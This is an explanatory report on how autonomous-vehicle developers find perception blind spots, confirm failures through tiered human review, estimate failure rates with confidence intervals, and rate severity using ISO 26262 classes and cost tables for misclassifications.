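The researchers recruited 300 workers for each task and used 300 images from each of two collections of indoor photographs. They created gaps in the training data, for example by removing kitchens with ovens. They scored each method by F1, which is high only when precision and catch rate are both high. Their method beat the bandit method by 31% on average. The advantage ranged from about 3% to 64%, depending on the model, the collection and the type of error.

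Most of the benefit of human input came from people describing what the model had used. With all 300 images, the two tasks together improved precision by 26% and catch rate by 10% over the same system without people. Adding "should know" to "really knows" accounted for only 5% of each. The method also performed poorly on relations between objects. When the missing clue was a woman at a table in a conference room, F1 was 0.13 in one collection and 0.08 in the other.

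A driving reviewer could do a version of both tasks by marking what a careful driver would watch at a junction and then naming what influenced the model. But the right answer at a junction depends on movement and on what other people are about to do, so success with photographs of rooms is weak evidence that the method would work there.

### Do groups of errors lead people to the right explanation?

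Other tools sort errors that engineers already have into groups of similar mistakes, which researchers call "slices". The tools collect these errors by comparing a model's answers with correct labels. A person then examines a slice and writes a hypothesis, such as "the detector misses stop signs in snow". The company might respond by collecting more snowy footage or keeping its cars out of snowy cities, so a wrong hypothesis could be expensive.

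In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often such hypotheses are right. They gave 15 computer science students 12 groups of 20 images each and collected 180 hypotheses about a model that detected objects in everyday photographs. Some groups came from one of two tools, Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random selections of the model's errors. The students didn't know which was which.

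To check a hypothesis, the researchers looked for up to 40 images that matched its description. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the same object. They found enough matching images to check 136 hypotheses.

| Source of the group | Hypotheses that were correct | Images that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
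|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The last column shows that a neat group can mislead. PlaneSpot's groups fitted the students' descriptions as well as Domino's did, but only about half the hypotheses were right. Across both tools, the number of matching images barely correlated with whether the hypothesis was correct.

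The likely reason is that the tools deliberately select errors. Suppose a model misses 10% of stop signs in every kind of weather, and the data include 1,000 stop signs in snow. It will miss about 100 of them. A tool could show a reviewer a group of 20 snowy images with 18 misses, and the reviewer would naturally blame the snow. The model detected about 900 of the snowy signs, which is evidence against that explanation, but the group includes only two of them.

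The students also often disagreed. Three people saw each group, and all three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the groups the tools produced. For 30%, they gave three different explanations. Experienced driving engineers might do better, but they would still need to test their hypotheses on images that the tool had not selected as errors.

Later tools let people test their own ideas, but studies of these tools haven't settled the matter. In *VISLIX*, by Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), six experts who had worked on driver assistance and automated driving spent half an hour exploring the errors of detectors for cars, people, dogs and chairs in ordinary photographs. One suspected that snow was a problem and searched for cars in snowy weather. The tool reported a precision of 0.38 and a catch rate of 0.27, based on 5 false detections and 8 missed cars, which implies only 3 correct detections.

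Sixteen cases are too few to settle the question, and the selection was probably biased. The tool searches the model's errors and then adds correct detections that closely resemble them, so it can leave out snowy scenes where the model did well. Johnson and colleagues found the same problem.

The experts noticed things that the tool had missed. One spotted a cluster of errors involving people with horses that the tool hadn't marked as a group. The same expert found that some apparent errors were cars the model had detected correctly but the human labeller had overlooked. The tool's written explanations were less reliable. According to one, the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when the more likely cause of the errors was that they were hiding part of the dog. The experts rated the tool well overall, but the study didn't check their conclusions on new images. The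 user study in *HiBug2* (2025) didn't do this either. It asked four practitioners which of two tools they preferred for finding errors in a classifier of bear species.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate hypotheses about conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits the condition, and the software tests whether errors become more common as the score rises. Unlike the older tools, it includes correct detections in the test. But the standard version keeps a hypothesis if errors rise steeply enough in any one part of the range of scores, so some hypotheses could pass by chance.

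Their benchmark comes closer to driving than the others. It has more than 12,000 images, including 3,769 from KITTI, a collection recorded from a car. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 42 groups of errors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning errors to these groups. The new method had a precision of 0.73 among its top ten results, compared with 0.63 for earlier methods. However, the researchers replaced every error outside the 42 groups with the correct answer, so the benchmark can test whether software rediscovers problems experts have already described, but not whether it finds new ones.

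Even a correct hypothesis may not explain what went wrong inside the model. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses models that first identify concepts a person can name and then use those concepts to reach an answer. This lets the method separate errors where the model got a concept wrong, as a driving model might if it mistook a wheelchair for a bicycle, from errors where it got every concept right but had rarely seen them together. For example, a model might recognise both a person and a wheelchair but make a poor forecast because few training scenes included the two on a motorway. To use the method, engineers must train this special type of model, which a driving company may not already have.

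### The ambulance and the large white car

Sometimes a model gives the same answer in two situations because it can't tell them apart. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues at MIT and Microsoft (2018) give the example of a car trained in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. When an ambulance approaches on a real road, the car confidently keeps driving. Matheson (2019) explains in *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* that such a car sees the ambulance as just another big white vehicle. More practice in the same simulator won't help, because the car has no way to represent the difference.

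Different real situations may look the same to the software. In this work, a situation as the software perceives it is a blind spot if the software's action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations it could be. "Large white vehicle alongside" is a blind spot if the action is unacceptable for any such vehicle, even if nearly all of them are vans. Reviewers can therefore confirm a blind spot from one unacceptable action, but they can't rule one out however many acceptable actions they see.

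People can reveal driving software's high-confidence errors in two ways. With corrections, a person watches the software drive and takes over when it does something unacceptable. With demonstrations, the person drives while the software records where it would have acted differently. Demonstrations may be easier to collect but are harder to interpret, because two different actions can both be fine. For example, a human driver might change lanes now and the software ten seconds later.

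Either way, the same perceived situation can collect conflicting labels. If the car passes nine vans and one ambulance, it gets nine "acceptable" labels and one "unacceptable". A majority vote would call the situation safe. The researchers instead used the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a standard way to combine unreliable labels:

1. Make a first guess about each situation from the average of its labels.
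2. Use these guesses to estimate how common blind spots are, and how often blind spots and safe situations each receive an "unacceptable" label.
3. Use those rates to revise the guess for each situation.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guesses stop changing.

Suppose the algorithm estimates that 5% of situations are blind spots and that 10% of the labels in a blind spot are "unacceptable". When labels come from corrections, the researchers assume that a safe situation never gets an "unacceptable" label, so one such label is enough to identify a blind spot. Ten "acceptable" labels in a row only lower the probability that a situation is a blind spot from 5% to 1.8%.

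Suppose that with demonstrations, harmless differences produce an "unacceptable" label 5% of the time in safe situations and raise the rate in blind spots to 15%. One "unacceptable" label in ten then raises the probability of a blind spot only from 5% to about 5.5%, while three in ten raise it to 39%. The same label can therefore be decisive evidence of a blind spot or almost no evidence, depending on how the person gave it.

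The software then trains a second model to predict blind spots in situations that no one has labelled. This works only if the blind spots correlate with something the software can detect, such as a vehicle's size or colour. When the second model predicts a blind spot, the software prompts a person for instructions.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on two simple video games, with a program playing the part of the human. In one, based on Flappy Bird, the player flies through gaps between pipes. Some pipes are copper and require flying low, but the software can't perceive what a pipe is made of. These are the results with a lenient judge, who objects only to serious mistakes:

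| When the software asks for help | Share of the time it asks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 13 |
| Using corrections | 14% | −125 |
| Using demonstrations, counting every difference | 23% | −186 |
| Never | 0% | −316 |
| Using demonstrations, after removing harmless differences | 5% | −373 |

Corrections gave the best result per question asked, but they closed only 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking. Cleaning up the demonstrations by removing harmless differences made the result worse than never asking. Because an expert player flies low from the start and never gets into the dangerous positions that the software would reach by itself, the cleaned-up demonstrations contained few signs of danger.

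The same problem could affect driving. Recordings of careful human drivers contain few of the awkward positions that a model would get into, so they are unlikely to reveal some of its blind spots. Takeovers by a safety driver are more informative because the model was driving until then. But they depend on the driver paying attention, which the simulated human in the game experiments always did.

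The warnings would also be of limited use to the car itself, which still can't tell an ambulance from a van and would have to ask for help near every large white vehicle. The map of blind spots may be more useful to engineers, who can examine the conflicting cases and work out what the model needs to perceive. When Matheson reported on the project in 2019, combining it with tests of real autonomous cars was still a future step.

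Real people also make careless mistakes, which software can mistake for blind spots. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) estimates the two separately. In one experiment, people had to memorise dishes and make them quickly in a kitchen task, without being able to see where the salt and sugar were. The software had to infer the people's blind spots from their actions, and it correctly identified the expected ones. But in a test where the software could not account for carelessness, it wrongly inferred extra blind spots from people's slips. A company that learns from takeovers faces a similar risk if it treats every takeover as proof that the model was wrong, because some happen when a safety driver misjudges a situation that the car was handling well.

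## Confirming failures and estimating how often they happen

A guided search covers the cases where errors are most likely, so it can show that a failure exists but not how often it happens. A company deciding whether to release new software needs a rate, such as the number of red lights run per million miles. To estimate that rate, reviewers have to confirm failures in a sample, and analysts have to know how the sample was chosen.

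*Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (Terres, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo calculated such rates from its tiered review. The lower tiers reject false alarms and escalate the other candidates, and the most expert tier confirms or rejects those that remain. A tier can use one reviewer per clip or several who have to agree. The lower tiers escalate anything doubtful, because a failure they wrongly reject is never counted.

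It would be simplest to review in batches, putting every sampled clip through all the tiers before calculating a rate. But Waymo's engineers want a rate as soon as possible after the driving, perhaps when reviewers have seen only 10% of the candidates. At that point, many clips are still waiting between tiers.

Researchers combined a broad filter with human checks well before robotaxis were common. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) describes running a dozen trigger algorithms on 5,512,900 trip files from SHRP 2, a large American study of ordinary drivers. People checked the results and identified 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, about one event per 1,300 files.

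Waymo's later accounts describe more automation. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) says the company compares rates of traffic-rule violations with targets, and that people also examine a selected sample of events. It adds that a data pipeline may start with manual triage and become more automated as it matures. Waymo described its AI Critic in December 2025 and again in August 2026, but neither account mentions tiers of reviewers or gives the Critic's catch rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 2023 method is still in use.

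### What a written definition has to settle

Two careful reviewers can watch the same clip and count different things. Terres and colleagues acknowledge that definitions and borderline cases are difficult, but don't cover them in their paper. In a vocabulary for studies of recorded driving, ISO (2018) calls for coding rules that researchers have tested thoroughly and standardized across studies. Such rules can be long; version 4.1 of the *Researcher Dictionary for Video Reduction Data* (2015) has about 80 pages of definitions for the categories that reviewers can choose from.

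The definition of a failure needs a threshold. According to Waymo's safety data, 45% of the crashes the company reported under a federal order involved a speed change of less than 1 mph, so a definition that ignored such light contact would exclude nearly half of them. Minor faults need thresholds too. If a car stops for a passenger with its rear in the traffic lane, reviewers need to know how much overlap counts as a failure.

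Near misses are harder to define. SHRP 2's definition, reproduced in *Multitasking additional-to-driving* (2020), covers any situation that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash. Reviewers must decide what counts as "rapid". The definition also leaves out a robotaxi that runs a red light at an empty junction, because nobody had to take evasive action. A company looking for blind spots therefore also needs some definitions based on what the car did wrong, regardless of how close it came to hitting anything.

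Reviewers also need to know where an event starts and ends. If a car brakes for the same phantom object three times in ten seconds, that could be one event or three. *AgenticConflictLens* (2026), which covers conflicts between road users in long traffic videos, starts an event at the first visible sign of conflict and ends it when the participants' paths separate or the visible response is over. Annotators also record who was involved, the type of conflict, any visible response and a short statement of the evidence, which a second annotator can check. For crashes and near-crashes, the *Data Dictionary for SynSHRP 2 Dataset* (2025) has separate fields for the start of the event, the start of the driver's reaction, the impact and the end.

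The rules should also specify what evidence reviewers may use. In *AgenticConflictLens*, annotators can use a detector's output to locate road users, but not to decide whether a conflict took place. This is a good rule for finding blind spots, since the model's own output may omit an object it failed to detect.

Finally, the definition must specify which driving counts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) finds either 456 or 576 driverless crashes in the same federal files, depending on the definition of "driverless". For driverless trips, Waymo enters "None" as the operator type, while Cruise, a former rival, entered a remote operator, so an analyst who counts only "None" leaves out every Cruise crash. Analysts also have to merge separate reports of the same crash from different companies.

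The estimate also depends on the denominator. Favarò and colleagues mention both events per mile and success rates per encounter. If a fleet moves from suburbs to a city centre, it will meet more traffic lights per mile, so it may run more red lights per mile even if the software is no worse at each light.

Trying a definition on real clips can expose its flaws before the count begins. *DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset of ordinary driving, needed three versions of its rule for "acceleration" before human reviewers were satisfied with the results. The first used a threshold for acceleration, the second looked for a rise in speed, and the third excluded the short movements of a car reversing back and forth. If a definition changes after the count has begun, reviewers have to recheck their earlier decisions, including the clips they rejected.

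### Calculating a rate before review is finished

Suppose a fleet drives 1 million miles and the algorithms collect 1,000 candidates. When an engineer asks for the rate, review has reached this point:

| Tier | Clips received | Clips reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 escalated |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 20 escalated |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 5 confirmed |

Five confirmed failures in a million miles is too low as an estimate, because reviewers haven't seen most of the candidates. Terres and colleagues scale up the confirmed count by the share of clips still waiting at each tier:

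rate = (confirmed ÷ miles) × (received ÷ reviewed, for each tier)

Working down from the top tier, and measuring distance in millions of miles, this gives

5 × (20/20) × (100/80) × (1,000/400) = 15.6 events per million miles

The top tier has finished its clips, so its factor is 1. The second tier has reviewed 80% of the clips it received, so each confirmed failure represents 1.25 failures among those clips. The first tier has reviewed 40% of the candidates, which multiplies the count by 2.5. Each confirmed failure therefore counts as 3.125 failures. Without the second tier's factor, the estimate would be 12.5, which assumes that the 20 clips waiting there are all false alarms.

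Terres and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning it would average out to the true rate if the process were repeated many times. The proof requires reviewers to pick clips at random within each tier. If first-tier reviewers instead start with the most alarming clips, and their first 400 include every real failure, then the other 600 contain none, so the factor of 2.5 is wrong and the estimate should be 6.25.

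### How wide the interval should be

With only five confirmed failures, chance has a large effect on the estimate. Analysts therefore report a confidence interval. A 90% interval comes from a method that would include the true rate in 90% of repeated studies. Terres and colleagues compared three methods:

- The Wald interval assumes that estimates follow a bell curve. In the example, the standard error is 3.125 × √5, or about 7.0, and the interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 4.1 to 27.1.
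- The parametric bootstrap treats the estimated rates as true, simulates the whole review many times and takes the middle 90% of the results.
- The gamma interval uses a lopsided curve that can't go below zero.

The gamma method calculates its two limits separately. The lower limit is about 6.2 events per million miles, the 5th percentile of a gamma distribution with a mean of 15.6 and a variance of 5 × 3.125², or 48.8. For the upper limit, the method adds one imaginary confirmed failure, which raises the mean to 18.75 and the variance to 58.6. The 95th percentile of this new distribution is about 32.9 events per million miles, more than five times the lower limit.

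The imaginary failure matters most when reviewers confirm no failures. The Wald and bootstrap intervals would then run from zero to zero, as if this kind of failure were impossible. With the same shares of clips reviewed, the gamma interval would run from zero to 9.4.

To test the methods, Terres and colleagues simulated reviews in which they knew the true rate, with 1,000 repetitions for each setting. For rare events at the lowest review rates, the Wald and bootstrap intervals included the true rate as little as 60% of the time. The gamma interval included it 97% of the time, but was up to three times as wide as the bootstrap interval. For common events, the bootstrap interval included the true rate at least 82% of the time. In a further test of 100,000 scenarios, only the gamma method was always reliable.

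Terres and colleagues recommend the gamma interval for safety-related events because an interval that is too narrow could make a dangerous failure rate appear to meet the release target. However, a very wide interval may not show whether new software is better than old. Finishing the review narrows the interval. If reviewers had seen all 1,000 candidates and confirmed 16, the interval would be 10.0 to 24.3, and the remaining uncertainty would come from having driven only a million miles.

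The gamma method comes from health statistics, where analysts combine weighted death rates from several age groups. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022) compared the original version with three modified ones in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*. Only the original always kept its intended coverage in their comparison, though its intervals were often too wide, and nobody has proved that it always will. Their agency, the US National Center for Health Statistics, was then suppressing or flagging death rates based on fewer than 20 deaths. Waymo typically had fewer than five to ten cases of the most important types of event.

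All three methods also assume that failures happen independently, which is doubtful for a blind spot. If a new road layout causes an error in every car that passes, all five confirmed failures could come from one junction on one evening. They would then be poor evidence of the rate elsewhere, and the interval would be too narrow. One remedy is to resample whole groups of related events. *TriDrive* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of warning systems for human drivers, resampled by driver. A robotaxi company could resample by junction or by day.

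### Giving some candidates more attention

Stratified sampling, which helps an audit cover rare conditions such as fog, also lets reviewers give priority to alarming clips without biasing the estimated failure rate. Analysts can group candidate clips into strata by the score an algorithm gave each one. They then calculate a rate for each stratum from its own random sample and add the rates together.

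Suppose 100 of the 1,000 candidates have high scores and 900 low scores, and a single tier makes all the decisions. Reviewers have time for 400 clips. They watch all 100 high-scoring clips and confirm 12 failures, then watch a random 300 of the low-scoring clips and confirm one. That failure counts as three because they watched only a third of the low-scoring clips, so the estimate is 15 failures per million miles, with a gamma interval of 8.3 to 27.9. A simple random sample of 400 would find about six of the 15 failures, and the interval would be 6.5 to 29.6.

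It is risky to concentrate reviews too heavily on high-scoring clips. Suppose reviewers watch all the high-scoring clips but only 45 of the low-scoring ones, and find no failures in those 45. The estimate drops to 12, but the upper limit rises to about 71 because each reviewed low-scoring clip now represents 20 clips, and the gamma method gives its hypothetical failure the largest weight in any stratum. Neyman allocation, a standard rule, guards against this by assigning more reviews to strata that are large or have more varied results.

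Software like Waymo's Critic could also contribute to the estimate directly. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human-labelled sample to correct a large number of machine labels. Suppose people review a random 500 of 10,000 candidates and confirm 30 failures, or 6%. The software marked 24 of the same 500 as failures, or 4.8%, and 4% of the other 9,500. The simplest form of the method adds the 1.2-percentage-point difference between people and software to the 4%, giving an estimate of 5.2%. The sample seems to have contained more failures than usual by chance, and the software's labels help correct for that.

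This estimate stays unbiased even when the software is biased, but only if people review a random sample. If they review only the complex cases the software picks, the correction doesn't hold for the rest. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a compromise in which people review more of the cases where the model is uncertain. Analysts then weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a clip with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten.

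The same paper handles repeated checking with "anytime-valid" intervals, which stay valid however often someone looks at the results. An ordinary 90% interval is valid only for one look at a time chosen in advance. If a manager checks every morning and approves the software the first time the upper limit falls below the target, the risk of a wrong approval is higher than the 90% level implies.

### When the filter or the reviewers are wrong

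Because the 2023 method assumes a perfect filter and perfect reviewers, its confidence interval doesn't allow for errors by either. In the example with 15.6 events per million miles, some plausible errors would change the estimate as follows:

| Error | Effect on the estimate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| The filter catches only 80% of failures | Too low | 19.5 |
| Each of the three tiers wrongly rejects 5% of real failures | Too low | 18.2 |
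| One of the five confirmed failures was a false alarm | Too high | 12.5 |

If the filter caught only 40% of failures, the true rate would be about 39, above the interval's upper limit of 32.9. Reviewing the remaining candidates would narrow the interval but not bring it closer to the true rate, because the missing failures were never among the candidates. Even if a random audit of 3,000 rejected clips found no failures, the filter could still have missed up to about 16,000 failures in a million miles.

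Wang and colleagues show that a few events missed by a filter can determine the result. They sampled clips from stretches of driving where at least one of three warning systems sounded an alert and from stretches where all three were silent. In driving with driver assistance switched on, the sample contained 28 events from the first group and five from the second. Each silent clip represented so much driving that those five events carried 99.7% of the total weight. One system's estimated catch rate was 41%, with an interval from 0 to 93%. The researchers sampled silent driving by closely spaced moments, and several moments could belong to one event, so the 99.7% doesn't mean the systems missed nearly every event.

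Reviewer errors can make the estimated rate too low or too high. If a first-tier reviewer rejects a real failure, no expert sees it, and correcting for such misses requires measuring separately how often they happen. False confirmations raise the rate, and each one matters because so few events make it through review. In the example, each adds 3.1 events per million miles.

*Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) describes a review of automatic emergency braking in which reviewers made both kinds of mistake. In 38 recorded events, the boxes that software had drawn around objects overlapped, a possible sign of a perception error. The three reviewers had specific instructions to flag such overlaps, but each flagged between 50% and 97% of them. In three other cases, at least one reviewer reported an overlap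 when the objects had only come close. All three missed one of the real overlaps, so requiring them to agree would not have caught it.

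## Rating severity by human judgement

A failure rate counts every failure equally. Five red lights run in a million miles could all have been at empty junctions, or a cyclist could have barely stopped in time at one of them. A company also needs to know how much harm each failure did or could do, so that it can decide what to fix first and whether to keep its cars on the road in the meantime. Software can calculate part of this from speeds and distances, but people have to decide which harm to rate and how much one kind of error matters compared with another.

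### Harm that happened, was likely or was possible

Suppose a robotaxi reads a red light as green and crosses a junction at 30 mph. A cyclist with the right of way brakes hard and stops a metre short of it. Three raters could give different answers to "How severe was this?", and all of them could be right:

| Question | Answer | What the rater relies on |
|---|---|---|
| What harm occurred? | None | The recording |
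| What harm was likely? | Perhaps a 1 in 10 chance of serious injury | An estimate of how cyclists usually react |
| What harm was possible? | Death | An assumption about the worst realistic outcome |

Actual harm is the easiest to check, but it depends heavily on luck. Rating possible harm removes the luck, but almost any error at speed could kill someone, so too many failures end up in the top class. Likely harm is usually the best guide to priorities, though "likely" needs a definition. If nine cyclists in ten would have stopped, the single most likely outcome is no injury, and a rating based only on that outcome ignores the one-in-ten chance that the cyclist would not have stopped.

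Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, compared actual with likely harm over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise. It ran the same software from the car's position and speed at that moment. If the simulated path overlapped with another road user's recorded path, a model of human reactions estimated whether that person would have braked or swerved in time. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Waymo sorted the remaining contacts by the injuries it would expect:

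| | No injuries | Light or moderate injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual contacts | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Simulated contacts | 16 | 13 | 29 |

If Waymo had rated only what happened, it would have seen just 4 of the 17 more serious events. But the simulation estimated only the probable outcome of each event rather than the worst possible one. It gave each road user a single reaction to each situation. For example, if a modelled cyclist stopped in time, the event counted as no contact even if a slower cyclist would have been hit.

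Authorities sometimes act on possible harm alone. In November 2026, Waymo filed a safety recall, a manufacturer's formal notice that a product has a safety defect, because its robotaxis could enter closed freeway lanes. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the defect, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already barred the robotaxis from state freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", after three of them drove into construction zones on separate occasions. A rating based on actual harm would have been zero, despite the danger to people working on foot in closed lanes.

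### The ISO 26262 classes

Waymo took its severity classes from ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions. Engineers who follow it rate each hazard on three scales, which Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) describe in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
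| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can usually avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe or life-threatening injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can |
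| 4 | | Almost every drive | |

Exposure measures how often a situation occurs, not how often the failure does. For brakes that could fail on a steep hill, it is how often a car is on a steep hill.

The three ratings together set the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how strict the development process must be. The levels run from A to D (strictest), and hazards below A need only ordinary quality management (QM). The standard uses a lookup table, but when all three ratings are 1 or higher, adding them gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM.

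For example, a hazard scores 10 and needs level D if it could kill someone (S3), arises in a situation that occurs on almost every drive (E4), and fewer than 90% of people could avoid it (C3). If the rater chooses S2 instead, the total is 9 and the level drops to C. The standard highly recommends deliberately injecting faults when testing individual software units for level D, but only recommends it for level C. Khastgir and colleagues point out that manufacturers prefer lower levels because they cost less, which can bias the ratings.

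ISO 21448 covers blind spots because they are not malfunctions. Reviewers can still use the severity classes to describe the harm, but ASILs were not designed to rank such errors.

The exposure scale is especially hard to apply to a robotaxi fleet. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that exposure can mean either how often a situation occurs or the share of driving time it takes up. A car that crosses a railway line on every trip has high exposure if measured by frequency but very low exposure if measured by time. The classes also describe the situations a single driver encounters. If each of 4,488 robotaxis encountered a situation once a year, the fleet would encounter it about 12 times a day.

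### Controllability without a driver

The standard defines controllability partly by what the driver can do, so its meaning is unclear when there is no driver. One approach is to assume the worst rating, C3. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) assigned it to every hazardous event of a fully automated vehicle, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) expects it in general once a vehicle no longer depends on a driver's constant supervision.

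This assumption can raise the required safety level. A potentially fatal hazard at E4 needs level B if nearly every driver could control it (C1), but level D if it is rated C3. Shah and Ibarra (2025), in *Controllability and Driving Automation*, object that the stricter level then applies even to parts that are unrelated to the automation and fail in the same ways as before. In their view, analysts must either accept the worst case or depart from the standard.

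The opposite mistake is to keep the old ratings. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) warns that the ratings of an ordinary car's parts assume a competent driver, who might press harder on the brake pedal when the power assistance fails or keep the car under control after a tyre bursts. If the automated system can't do the same, those ratings are too low. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) more broadly criticises the industry's safety terms for assuming human supervision.

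*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures to fill the gap. "Transferability" is the system's ability to hand over to a backup that brings the car to a safe state in time. "Predictability" is how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do before they have to respond. Transferability has four classes, from T0 (a seamless handover) to T3 (no workable backup), and engineers compare the class the system was designed to meet with the class the evidence supports. A car designed to pull onto the shoulder might be designed for T1 but achieve only T2 when the shoulder is blocked and it has to stop in its lane.

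The backup may be little help with blind spots, because a confident error may never trigger it. The main protection is then other people's reactions, which are poor when the car does something unexpected, such as driving through a red light.

In the near miss, the cyclist's braking belongs under controllability. A rater might choose C2 instead of C3 because most cyclists would have stopped, which lowers the total from 10 to 9. If the rater also reduces severity from S3 to S2 because she was unhurt, the total drops to 8. The rater has then counted her quick reaction twice, and the rating has fallen from D to B.

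### Giving each kind of error a cost

Reviewers may find thousands of errors in a model's labels, too many to rate one by one. They can instead assign a severity score to each kind of error. According to *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023), the usual scores for object detectors don't reflect how severe different confusions are. Mistaking a tree for a pole may not matter, while mistaking a person for a pole could be critical. The direction of the confusion matters too, since it may be worse to mistake a child for a dog than a dog for a child.

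*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) ranks such errors with one to four plus signs. The table below roughly triples the cost with each additional plus sign and adds a cost of 1 for confusing a car with a truck. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Real object | Model reports a pedestrian | Model reports a vehicle | Model reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0 | 10 | 100 |
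| Vehicle | 3 | 0, or 1 for the wrong type | 30 |
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Now suppose two detectors each make 100 errors. Detector A confuses a car with a truck 95 times and misses a pedestrian 5 times. Detector B does so 80 and 20 times. With equal weights they tie at 100, but with the costs in the table the totals are very different:

- Detector A: 95 × 1 + 5 × 100 = 595
- Detector B: 80 × 1 + 20 × 100 = 2,080

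Detector A wins at any weight above 1 for a missed pedestrian, so the exact number doesn't affect this ranking, but it can affect others. Suppose detector C confuses cars and trucks 300 times but misses only 4 pedestrians. At a weight of 100, C scores 700 and loses to A, but at a weight of 1,000, it scores 4,300 and beats A's 5,095. A company should therefore test whether its choice of detector changes across the range of weights reasonable people might pick.

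That range can be wide. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) collected 5,045 answers from 520 members of the public, who rated the severity of confusions in street scenes. Confusing a car with a bus had a severity of 1, and participants could rate other errors up to a million times worse. They were randomly assigned to imagine being either a passenger in the car or someone outside it. For mistaking a person for drivable road, the average severity was about 55,000 from the passenger's perspective and 324,000 from outside. Men's average was about 40,000 and women's about 447,000.

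Costs like these can also change what a model outputs. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a model gives an object a 60% chance of being street and a 40% chance of being a dog. If missing a dog is twice as bad as imagining one, the expected cost is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for choosing "street" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for choosing "dog", so the model should output "dog". Models normally pick the most probable class, which treats every error as equally bad. *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (2019) calls this default the "robotistic" table and contrasts it with an "egoistic" one that considers only the car's passengers.

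When Chan and colleagues applied the public's average severity ratings to a model that labels every pixel in an image, the share of human pixels it found rose from 91.8% to 94.3%, while its precision for humans fell from 88.2% to 85.5%. Disagreements between groups of participants had little effect, with the share found ranging from 93.7% to 94.6%. Ratings from participants who imagined being outside the car produced the lowest share, although they rated missing a person as more severe than those who imagined being passengers did. They also rated mistaking other things for people as more severe, and only the relative ratings affect the model's output.

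### Why the kind of error is not enough

In the cost table, the penalty for labelling a pedestrian as a vehicle is a tenth of the penalty for missing the pedestrian. In the Tempe crash, labels of this kind led to wrong forecasts of the woman's path, and the car kept going much as if it had not detected her. The table scores only the pair of true and predicted classes, so it does not account for how a wrong label affects the forecast.

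Distance and position can reverse a ranking. Suppose all five pedestrians that detector A missed were in the car's path, while 18 of the 20 that detector B missed were behind a fence. If a missed pedestrian behind a fence counts as 1, detector B's total falls to 80 + 18 + 200 = 298, about half of A's 595. Such harmless misses are probably common. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) places 70% to 84% of missed objects in its "safe" zone by one measure based on braking.

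Speed affects both the chance of a collision and how severe the injuries are. In the simulations in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021), a car recovered from misclassifications more easily when it started slowly. A faster car covered more ground between classifications, so it had fewer chances to correct an error. Khastgir and colleagues wrote rules for a slow driverless pod in which the severity rating rises with speed. A collision with a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h is rated S1 if the pod is travelling below 11 km/h, S2 from 11 to 16 km/h and S3 above that.

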